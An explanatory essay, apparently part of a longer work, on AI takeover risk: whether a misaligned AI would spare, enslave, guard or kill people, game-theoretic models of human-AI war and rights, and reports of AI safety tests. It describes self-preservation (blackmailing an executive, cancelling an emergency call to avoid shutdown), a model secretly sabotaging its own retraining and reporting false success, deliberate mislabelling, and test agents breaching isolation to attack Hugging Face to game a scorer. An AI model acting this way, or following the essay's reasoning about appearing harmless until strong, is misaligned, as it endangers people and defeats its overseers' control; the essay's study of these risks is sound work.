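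Whether an AI that cares slightly about people would spare them depends on how it values them. Suppose it values each kilogram of living human a billionth as much as a kilogram of paperclips. It would still turn everyone into paperclips, because it would value each kilogram more that way. Christiano's argument works only if the AI would give up a billionth of all resources for people to survive at all. People often value things this way. Someone who wouldn't pay to save one particular beetle might still pay something to stop beetles from going extinct.

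### Where a slight preference could come from

Training might lead an AI to care about people. Much of the human writing it learns from expresses concern for them, and its developers will have tried to make it share that concern. Christiano doubts that training produces simple goals, and he sees many ways in which an AI might care slightly about the civilisation that made it. Another commenter suggests that an AI might learn to respect the boundaries of any creature that can be wronged. Such an AI wouldn't want to create people, but it would avoid wronging those who already exist.

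An AI with no concern for people might still spare them to please someone else. If it later met a powerful alien civilisation that valued other species, it could offer to hand over the people it had kept. Christiano also describes a deal that needs no meeting, in which people who had kept control of their own AIs run simulations of AIs that believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind. These arguments are speculative, but even a tiny chance of a large reward would be enough for the AI to give up a billionth of its resources.

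### When a slight preference wouldn't be enough

Christiano lists several cases in which people might die anyway, and he estimates a chance of around 50% that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, estimates a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die.

An impatient AI might be unwilling to delay its plans in order to spare people. An AI that values next year's gains at half of today's loses 5.6% of the total value if everything it plans is delayed by a month. An AI that values them at 99% of today's still loses 0.08%, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. So an AI loses as little by sparing people as Christiano says only if it hardly discounts the future at all. In the earlier comparison of taxing people with replacing them, patience instead favored replacing them, because that AI gave people no weight and looking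 further ahead only made it value their land more.

A race between AIs would also increase how much an AI had to give up to save people. Suppose two AIs are expanding into space and will each end up with half of what they can reach. If one of them stops for a month to protect Earth's climate, it might end up with only a tenth, losing 40% of everything within reach. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI that was still weak might also kill many people while taking over, more because they were a threat than for their resources.

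The AI might also care about something that only resembles people. A customer-service system that learned to pursue high ratings might come to value satisfied customers, and then find that simulated customers were easier to satisfy and needed no food. Soares compares this to people who want to preserve the wilderness but might redesign it so that animals no longer suffer. The animals might not recognise the result. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he would count replacing people with improved copies as killing them.

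### How Soares and Yudkowsky reply

Soares says in the discussion that he wrote the post to explain what an indifferent AI would do, and that whether AIs will be indifferent is a separate question. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. The concern would have to survive as the AI became far more capable and reflected on its own goals. He agrees that an AI might sell records of people's brains to aliens, but he is unconvinced by the more abstract arguments for cooperating with distant strangers. He also doubts that AIs would fight each other for long, because he expects one to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right about that, the danger Christiano considers greatest would matter less.

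Yudkowsky argues that an AI might not leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth even though it would give up little by doing so. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a billionaire with $170 billion. Giving away $77 would be about as big a sacrifice for Arnault as the gap would be for the AI, yet a stranger who asked him for $77 would probably not get it. Arnault can afford the gift, but he would make it only if he wanted to. Even if he gave away his fortune at random, $77 at a time, it would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend money on.

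This defeats the argument that people would be safe just because space is large. It is weaker against Christiano's argument, because he doesn't think the AI's interests would be random. People would have built it and supplied nearly everything it first learned, so they are more likely than most things to feature in its goals. Those goals might be bad for people, though, and Christiano says that a slight preference for their death would also be enough reason for the AI to kill them.

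*Resources for Chapter 5*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, names two claims as central to their case. The first is that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. The second is that AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. Christiano disagrees with the second claim, and neither side has much evidence about what an AI far more advanced than today's would come to value.

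If an AI cared slightly about people, they might survive with only a tiny share of the universe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that this outcome is likely and that the risk of extinction comes mainly from the transition, before the AIs have mature technology. The figures for sunlight support this. An AI that still depends on Earth would give up a large part of what it has by leaving people their land, while one that has harnessed the Sun would give up less than a billionth.

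### What happened to the horses

Horses show what can happen to a population that is no longer useful to a much more capable species. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* that the American horse population fell by over 80% from its peak around 1910. The same fall would reduce humanity from about 8.2 billion people to 1.6 billion.

Horse numbers fell when cars and tractors took over most of horses' work, because owners stopped paying to feed and breed so many. Nobody had to hate horses for this to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some horses were still useful on farms and in sport, and that the rest survived because people liked them. They think fewer would have survived if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride.

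Horses depended on people in ways that people don't yet depend on AI. Owners decided how many foals to breed, which meant much of the decline in horse numbers could happen without killing. People have children without anyone's permission, and they farm their own food. An AI that wanted their land would have to move them, starve them or kill them, unless it waited for their numbers to dwindle.

Soares uses horses to argue that affection is what saves a species once it is no longer useful. Christiano could use the same history to argue that a little affection can be enough to keep many of its members alive, since millions of horses are still alive even though most people never buy one. But horses had some luck, because many people enjoy the company of animals, whereas an AI would have to get any fondness for people from its training. Even well-loved horses live largely on their owners' terms,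 since owners choose which horses may breed and can sell the ones they no longer want.

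## When would an AI treat people as a threat?

Unlike horses, which could do nothing to the people who stopped breeding them, people could seriously harm an AI, at least at first. This might give the AI a reason to attack them even if it wanted neither their labour nor their land. The strength of that reason would depend on how powerful the AI was, because people who could destroy it in its first year might be unable to slow it down ten years later.

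### What people could do to it

The company that runs an AI can shut it down or retrain it to pursue a different goal. Omohundro's chess robot had good reason to prevent a shutdown. Both dangers are greatest while the AI runs only on its developer's computers. They shrink once copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control, and they end when nobody can find and reach every copy. Even then, the developer might still have the original and could study it to predict what the copies would do.

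People could also threaten an AI by building a rival AI, a danger Soares raises in *But why would the AI kill us?*. They could do this even if they could no longer switch the first AI off, because a laboratory that lost control of one system would still have the knowledge and chips to train another. The threat would end when people no longer had enough chips and electricity, or when the first AI was so far ahead that a newcomer couldn't catch up.

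People could use bombs and sabotage to damage the power stations, cables and data centres an AI runs on. They could do this even if they couldn't win a war, so they might still be dangerous long after they had lost any hope of regaining control. An attack would harm the AI most while it depended on the same grid and chip factories as everyone else, though people would then suffer too. The danger would fade as the AI gained defences, spare factories and repair robots.

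If there were several AIs of similar strength, people could help one against another. Suppose two rival AIs each control 49% of the world's industry and people control the other 2%. People couldn't defeat either AI, but they could give either one a majority. People would remain a threat until one AI won, the AIs made peace, or people had nothing left to contribute. This might take a long time, since the threat depends more on how evenly matched the AIs are than on how people compare with them.

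### Why fighting is usually a bad deal

Most countries could badly damage their neighbours, yet most are at peace with them. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon offered an explanation called the *bargaining model of war*. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AIs with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. The AI side could be one system, many copies of it or an alliance of different AIs. He leaves out much weaker systems, which pose little risk, and much stronger ones, which would have no need to bargain with people.

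Suppose that people and an AI are in dispute over land, electricity and computing power, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability 0.9, and the war costs each side 0.05. On average, fighting gives them

AI: 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

People: 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05

The AI should therefore accept any deal that gives it at least 0.85. People should accept any deal that leaves them at least 0.05, so the AI can get up to 0.95. Any split that gives the AI between 0.85 and 0.95 is better for both sides than war.

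Goldstein uses a slightly different version, in which war destroys a fixed share of the total before the winner takes the rest. If that share were 10%, the AI would expect 0.81 from war and people would expect 0.09, so any split that gave the AI between 0.81 and 0.91 would be better for both than fighting.

These deals reflect each side's power and need not be fair. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.999 and its losses from a war were only 0.0001, it would give up at most 0.0011, or about a tenth of one per cent, to avoid fighting. People could get better terms by making war more damaging to the AI. If they could raise its losses to 0.30, an AI with a 0.9 chance of winning would accept as little as 0.60.

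Being dangerous could either protect people or get them killed. The AI has a reason to make a deal with people if they would use their weapons only when attacked, but a reason to disarm or kill them first if they might use the weapons anyway. It would have to guess what people intend, because the same missiles could be used for defense or for a first strike.

### Disagreeing about who would win

The two sides can reach a deal only if they roughly agree about what would happen in a war. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9, people put it at 0.6, and each side expects to suffer war damage equal to 0.05 of what is at stake. The AI demands at least 0.85 of the total, but people offer no more than 0.65, because they expect to get 0.35 by fighting. With these losses, a deal is possible only if the AI's estimate is no more than 0.10 above people's.

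Goldstein expects larger disagreements than this. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and researchers understand little about how AI systems make decisions. The two sides have never fought before, so neither has a record of victories and defeats. Familiar weapons may not work as expected either. A virus that kills people does nothing to a computer, and an AI may act much faster than a general can respond.

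All this makes the outcome hard to predict, but two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. He answers that people and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people doubt AI could ever be more than an obedient tool. Someone certain that the AI would lose would offer it at most 0.05, the amount saved by not fighting.

Exchanging information honestly would help, but each side has reasons to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strength. Some strengths also disappear once the other side knows about them. An AI that had secretly broken into a power grid's control systems could prove it by describing how, but engineers would then lock it out. People would likewise be unwise to tell the AI where they had hidden a backup shutdown system.

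### When one side is getting stronger

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning may still fight if those odds are about to change. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side can't bind itself to honor the terms once it grows stronger.

Suppose the AI has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today but will have a 0.95 chance in two years, and each side would still lose 0.05 by fighting. People can get 0.45 by fighting now. If they wait, the AI will be able to get 0.90 by fighting, so it will have no reason to leave them more than 0.10. The AI may promise today to leave them half, but nobody will be able to enforce that promise in two years, so people have a reason to attack now.

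The AI could try to avoid a war by letting people have everything until it grows stronger. This would work if the next two years mattered to people as much as all the time afterwards. Suppose instead that the later period is worth ten times as much to them, and that whoever wins a war now keeps the winnings in both periods. Fighting then gives people 0.45 × 11 = 4.95, while the best possible deal gives them 1 + (0.10 × 10) = 2, so they do better by fighting even if the AI offers them everything it can today.

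The AI does better by delaying the war. It can get only 0.45 by fighting now but at least 0.90 by waiting, so it should keep the peace and try to look harmless. But if it expects people to see through this and attack, it may prefer to attack first. Suppose striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 0.1. The AI then gets 0.55 if it strikes first and 0.35 if people do. It still does better to wait unless it thinks the chance that people are about to attack is above 64%. In this example, people have more reason than the AI to start the war, and the AI's reason comes mainly from its fear that they will attack.

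Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting a bomb. He also reports that some historians think the First World War began because Germany wanted to stop Russia from gaining on it. The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Fearon argued in later work that two sides can often adjust to a gradual shift by renegotiating as it happens, but a sudden one leaves no time for this.

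An AI's power might grow suddenly if it helped to design its own successors. Goldstein adds that larger models sometimes acquire abilities that smaller ones lacked. This is weaker evidence of a sudden shift, because a jump in one ability might not make an AI much more likely to win a war, which also depends on hardware, allies and access to weapons.

The commitment problem can also prevent the AI from accepting an off switch. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, and a working off switch would cut the AI's chance of winning to 0.1. Once the AI accepted the switch, people would have no reason to leave it a share of more than 0.15, but it could have expected 0.45 from fighting beforehand. A compromise is difficult because the switch changes how strong each side will be in the next negotiation. People face the same problem if the AI is free to improve itself.

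Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, and especially how much AIs can improve other AIs. If the AI's chance of winning stayed at 0.5, a split that gave it between 0.45 and 0.55 would remain acceptable to both sides. But somebody would have to enforce the limit on every developer, including those that expected to profit from breaking it.

### Could a war stay limited?

A war need not end with one side destroying the other. Countries have often fought over a single province or avoided using their worst weapons. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3.

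Both sides do best if both hold back, but holding back is a mistake if the other side won't. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often reach this confidence without negotiating, by noticing an obvious place to stop, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear weapons and ordinary bombs. Such a limit works best if it protects both sides. For example, an army that spares the enemy's civilians can hope that the enemy will spare its own.

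An AI might have no civilians or cities, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return. People might also be unable to attack the AI without hitting their own side, because many data centres are in or near cities. Goldstein considers artificial limits, such as publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if the AI attacked that city. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be about its borders. This would help only if the AI kept its important computers there, and an AI that expected a war would have good reason to put them elsewhere.

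### Giving AIs rights to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein propose a way to make peace more attractive. They start from present law, under which an AI is property. If its goals match only 40% of its owner's, the owner will want to replace it with a system whose goals match 80%, and the police and courts will support the owner. The AI therefore has a reason to resist its owner and everyone who might help its owner. In tests, some models that learned of a planned replacement have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere.

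The company also lacks a strong incentive to be careful, because it gains the whole benefit of replacing the AI while everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back.

In their model, each side can either attack the other, meaning that it tries to disempower it permanently, or ignore it:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

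If the AI ignores people, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring it. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the AI faces the same choice. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

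Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off might help, but people would have to give up something valuable every time they respected it, and the AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep respecting it for long.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and their goals often differ from people's. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could go to court if the other broke the deal. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But small contracts would give both sides a reason to keep the courts running.

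Each trade in the model is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking. If both expect to keep trading for at least that long, peace is the better choice for each, as long as the other doesn't attack.

That last condition matters because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too. If the trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, people should choose it only if they think the AI is more likely than not to do the same. If it is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the AI will do the same is enough. The paper suggests that granting the rights might itself help convince AIs that people meant to keep the peace.

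### What could go wrong with the trade

Salib and Goldstein leave out that people and AIs may value future gains less than present ones. In a footnote, they say that including this would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is true only for a very patient trader. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, its value must fall by less than 0.06% from one trade to the next. This is easy if the two sides trade every day, but if they trade once a month, they can't discount the future by more than about 0.7% a year.

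A small risk that the trade will end has the same effect. If there is a 0.1% chance before each new trade that the other side attacks or stops needing anything, the expected value of trading is again about 3,000. Cooperation in the model depends on neither side knowing when the trade will end. If both knew when the last trade would be, each would want to attack just before it. Each would then want to attack before the other did, and so on back to the first trade.

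Growth in AI power is therefore as much of a problem for their proposal as for other deals. If people expect an AI not to need them in ten years, they can also expect it to stop trading with them then. The authors reply that even a very capable AI might buy human labour because of comparative advantage. But like Noah Smith, they accept that this argument fails if AI and people compete for something scarce, such as energy.

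Another objection is that rights would make AIs more dangerous, since an AI that can earn money can buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights make a difference only for AIs of intermediate power. People can control a weak AI whatever rights it has, and rights won't restrain an AI that can defeat people with almost no losses. For AIs in between, they argue that the gain from trade will usually outweigh the added danger. They would also make the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and they would not give it rights to privacy, to copy itself freely or to improve itself.

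There is evidence that trade makes violence between humans less likely. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence than others. But in these cases, neither side expected the other to become thousands of times more productive and stop needing to trade. Even between humans, trade has not always prevented war. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

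### Guarding people or killing them

An AI that had won or avoided a war would still have to decide what to do about people who might cause trouble later. It could kill them, watch them or take away what made them dangerous.

In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt to build a rival, especially since people would try to evade the monitoring. A commenter replies that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with what human bodies need, and far less than a trillionth of everything the AI would eventually have. The commenter adds that the guards could also run the places where people lived.

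They may both be right, but about different times. Suppose that guarding one person takes 1,000 watts, about ten times what a human body uses. Guarding eight billion people would then take 8 terawatts, or 40% of all the energy humanity uses now. An AI that had just taken over the world's existing power stations could hardly spare that much, but one that had captured the Sun's whole output would need only about two trillionths of 1% of it.

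The AI might not have to watch everyone. Training an advanced AI takes a large number of chips, so it could guard the chip factories and data centres and ignore a fishing village. It could also be selective in disarming people, and take their missiles but not their kitchen knives. Guarding factories and data centres would work less well if better methods let people train a dangerous AI on a few thousand chips, which are much easier to hide than a data centre.

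Killing people has drawbacks too, because some would probably survive the first attack and fight back, and an AI that needed workers would lose them. But guarding people uses resources for as long as there are people to guard, while killing everyone uses them only once. If guarding takes 1 unit of resources a year and killing everyone takes 60, an indifferent AI that expects to exist for a thousand years has a reason to kill. If it cares about people even slightly, it may be willing to keep using 1 unit a year, which would be a tiny part of a mature AI's resources.

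Christiano makes a similar point about very powerful AIs in his comment on the same post. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Besides war between AIs, he worries mainly about a weak AI, which might have no reliable way to make people harmless except by killing them. It might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threat. A new AI has no record of carrying out threats, so it might have to hurt people before anyone believed it.

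Another commenter observes that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity may fail. The survivors would then know what to expect from the next one, and might shut down AIs that had done nothing wrong. Later AIs would therefore have more to fear from people and more reason to attack them first.

War between AIs would be dangerous for people even if neither AI was hostile to them. Each might seize farms and power stations for its own use, or destroy them so that its enemy couldn't use them. Siding with the winner might not protect people either. Another commenter points out that European colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered much of the world. The people of Tlaxcala helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs in 1521 and received some privileges for it, but they too came under Spanish rule.

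### Need and danger

The balance between an AI's need for people and its fear of them changes as it grows stronger:

| Stage | How much the AI needs people | How much it has to fear from them | What it has most reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs only on its developer's computers | Completely | They can switch it off or retrain it at any time | Cooperate, or appear to |
| It has copies elsewhere, but people run the power stations and chip factories | Very much | They can cut its power, destroy its computers or build a rival | Hide, bargain or make threats |
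| Machines could keep it running without people, but would produce far less | For most of its output | They still have weapons and may be able to build a rival | Protect its workers and disarm everyone else |
| Machines do every job better than people | Hardly at all | Little, unless they can help another AI against it | Guard people or kill them, whichever takes less |
| Its industry extends far beyond Earth | Not at all | Almost nothing | Whatever its goals favour |

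At first, an AI would depend heavily on people, and they could do it serious harm, because they control the physical things it needs. A technician who can repair a power line can also cut it, and the engineers who make an AI's chips could make chips for its rival. The AI's dependence and the danger to it tend to fall together as robots take over these jobs, because it no longer needs the technicians and engineers, and they lose their easiest way to harm it. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, AIs might take longer than people usually expect to gain an overwhelming advantage, which would prolong this dangerous transition.

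If the danger people pose to the AI falls before its need for their labour does, the AI controls the world's weapons and data centres but still can't run the mines and the grid by itself. It has little reason to kill people and a strong reason to keep them working, so forced labour is most likely in this case.

If an AI stops needing human labor while people can still threaten it, people are in more danger of being killed. Robots can then do all the work, but governments still have missiles, and laboratories can still train a rival AI. The AI would lose nothing useful by killing people and would be safer without them. It might still hold back if it wasn't confident of winning, or if people could credibly promise to leave it alone.

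An AI's need for people could easily fall before their power to threaten it does, since the AI could wait for companies to replace their workers without taking any weapons or data centres from people. But armies are also buying autonomous weapons, and a government that let AI systems run its defences would give up much of its power to threaten those systems.

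## How do today's AI systems act when people stand in their way?

AI companies test what their systems do when somebody plans to switch them off or give them a different goal. The systems are usually AI agents built on *language models*, which learn from huge amounts of text. The test scenarios are invented, and nobody gets hurt. But in at least one large case outside such a scenario, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

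### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment* with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They gave each AI model they tested control of the email system at Summit Bridge, a fictional company, and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair.

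Claude 4's system card, a report on the model's safety tests, included an early version of this scenario. Willison writes in a blog post, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, that Anthropic then tested 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

The models had two reasons to act against Kyle. He was going to shut them down, and the company's new strategy conflicted with the goal in their instructions. The researchers tested each reason separately. When there was only a conflict over goals, every model sometimes leaked secret documents to an outsider who shared its goal. When there was only the threat of being replaced, some models blackmailed Kyle even though their replacement would pursue the same goal. The models almost never did anything harmful when they had neither reason.

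These results don't show which reason matters more, because leaking and blackmail are different acts. Later reruns of the blackmail scenario give a partial answer. Small models that faced only the threat blackmailed Kyle in 0–1% of runs, and did so more often only when they had both reasons. DeepSeek Chat, a larger model, blackmailed him in 24% of runs with the threat alone and 72% with both reasons.

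Models also behaved differently when they thought the situation was real. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. So the high rates don't come only from models acting out a scenario they had recognized as a test, although what a model writes isn't proof of what it believes.

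The scenario gave the models few other options. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as admitting that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". A real assistant could usually appeal to someone else, and it would rarely receive emails revealing an affair by the executive who plans to replace it.

### Newer models on the same test

Some newer models pass this test completely. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a perfect score for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Independent researchers reran the scenario on 22 models in 2026 and got no blackmail from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, even when they told the models that no human would review their actions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed Kyle in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94%.

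A model might score 0% because it has learned not to blackmail people or because it recognises a famous test. In the 2026 rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test and then refused. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompts meant to improve ethical reasoning, also repeats two of the 2025 scenarios. Whichever prompt they received, the models clearly refused to send confidential files to a competitor. The researchers conclude that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

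Passing the test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later Claude models.

In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a model on good responses to close copies of its tests, which reduced the rate of harmful acts only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind them, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement with a dataset about 28 times smaller, in which the model advises users who face ethical dilemmas. This suggests that models learn more from reasons than from examples of correct behaviour. Anthropic says its methods still can't rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in some situation.

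### Sabotage and false labels

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro works for an AI laboratory that is about to train a model in a way that Gemini thinks will stop it from withdrawing consent. Gemini has objected twice, and the project leader has restricted where it can post. In one run, Gemini secretly altered the experiment so that the training would change nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions.

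Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Across 220 runs, the other 11 models hid their interference only once, but many of them interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs. The researchers had adjusted the scenario while trying it on Gemini and a few other models, so readers can't use these rates to rank the models. In 12 of its runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test.

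In another experiment, which involved retraining future models, Claude had to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. In every case, the other model had refused for ethical reasons, for example because the work would support mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

When the prompt said that this label would help to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt instead said that the opposite label would count against a response, the figure fell to 16.7%. A stricter definition of the labels reduced the 85.6% rate to 6.7%, largely because the model then declined to give a label. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to show concern about.

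Claude's written reasoning was mostly about preserving refusals it thought were right, though Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes mentioned future versions of itself. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, Claude didn't seem to be protecting its own operation. A model can therefore work against its developers out of concern for people or for other AIs. This is still dangerous, because the model may be wrong and its developers may not find out what it has done.

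### Human lives against the model's survival

In the harshest scenario from 2025, a model can let someone die to keep running. The executive who ordered its shutdown is trapped in an overheating server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the call to emergency services.

In the 2026 rerun, DeepSeek V3.2 cancelled the call in all 100 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so in at most 1%. Kimi K2.6 cancelled it in only 4%, although it had blackmailed Kyle in 71%, so how often a model does one kind of harm doesn't reliably predict how often it does another.

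DeepSeek V4 Pro cancelled the call in 91% of runs, but in only 10–13% when its instructions included a sentence against jeopardising human safety. A system determined to survive no matter what wouldn't change its behaviour this much because of one sentence. The scenario is also very artificial, since no sensible company would let an email assistant cancel an ambulance.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tests the same conflict through repeated choices. Several AI agents need resources to keep running. They can draw on a permitted supply, help each other, or take from a forbidden supply that people critically need. Of the 11 models tested, some behaved ethically throughout, some exploited the forbidden supply, and others did so only in certain conditions. Agents with a simulated sense of guilt broke the rule less often. The design covers more options than a single dilemma does, but it includes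 little about the people who would suffer beyond a mention in the rules, and a model may treat the exercise as a game.

AI systems can act very differently when the prompt describes their situation as a game. In another simulation, reported in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o was running out of energy and attacked another AI agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The five other models in this comparison never attacked. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that there were only six trials per condition. The possible victims were also AI agents instead of people.

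### "Humans should be enslaved by AI"

Some language models have written that AI should enslave people. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o and another model, which means they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the examples were 6,000 pieces of code that had security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a researcher asking a model for three philosophical thoughts and getting a reply that included "Humans should be enslaved by AI."

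Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*, because training on a narrow task had changed the models' behaviour on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o gave troubling answers to non-coding questions about 20% of the time, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. *Nature* later published a version of the study with rates as high as 50% for some models. Both figures include praise for Nazis and dangerous advice, so remarks about enslaving humans were rarer. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention to deceive mattered more than the flaws.

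Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. They then used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about two million patterns, and looked for those that had grown stronger.

The most influential pattern usually appears when the model processes the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. Several other influential patterns involved sarcasm and fiction.

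On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give someone faulty code without warning them, so training on such code strengthens the villain character, including its views about humanity. In some models that reason in writing before they answer, the reasoning included references to taking on a "bad boy persona".

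In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar patterns in four other models and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material did. A model may learn the character from the stories, but it seems to need practice answering as that character before it does so generally.

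### A goal or an imitation?

An AI with the goal of enslaving people would reliably act to achieve it. Betley's models only wrote that enslavement would be good, and they did so in only some of their answers. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the malicious answers from a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. This behavior looks more like a role the model was playing than a plan it was following.

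An AI agent that is only imitating a villain can still do harm, because if it has access to email, its threats reach real people. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found emergent misalignment under realistic conditions. Ordinary safety training made their model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The problem went away when they broke the link the model had learned between cheating on its training tasks and bad behaviour in general.

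Fiction can also improve behaviour. Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were unrelated to the blackmail test. If good characters can influence a model this much, hostile machines like those in *R.U.R.* and *The Matrix* might too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

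In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also broke into a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

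According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI and two independent research groups published reports in August, though OpenAI did not disclose some details. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' motives.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool the program that would score their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but they believed the program would check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks without attacking anyone.

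METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
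| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

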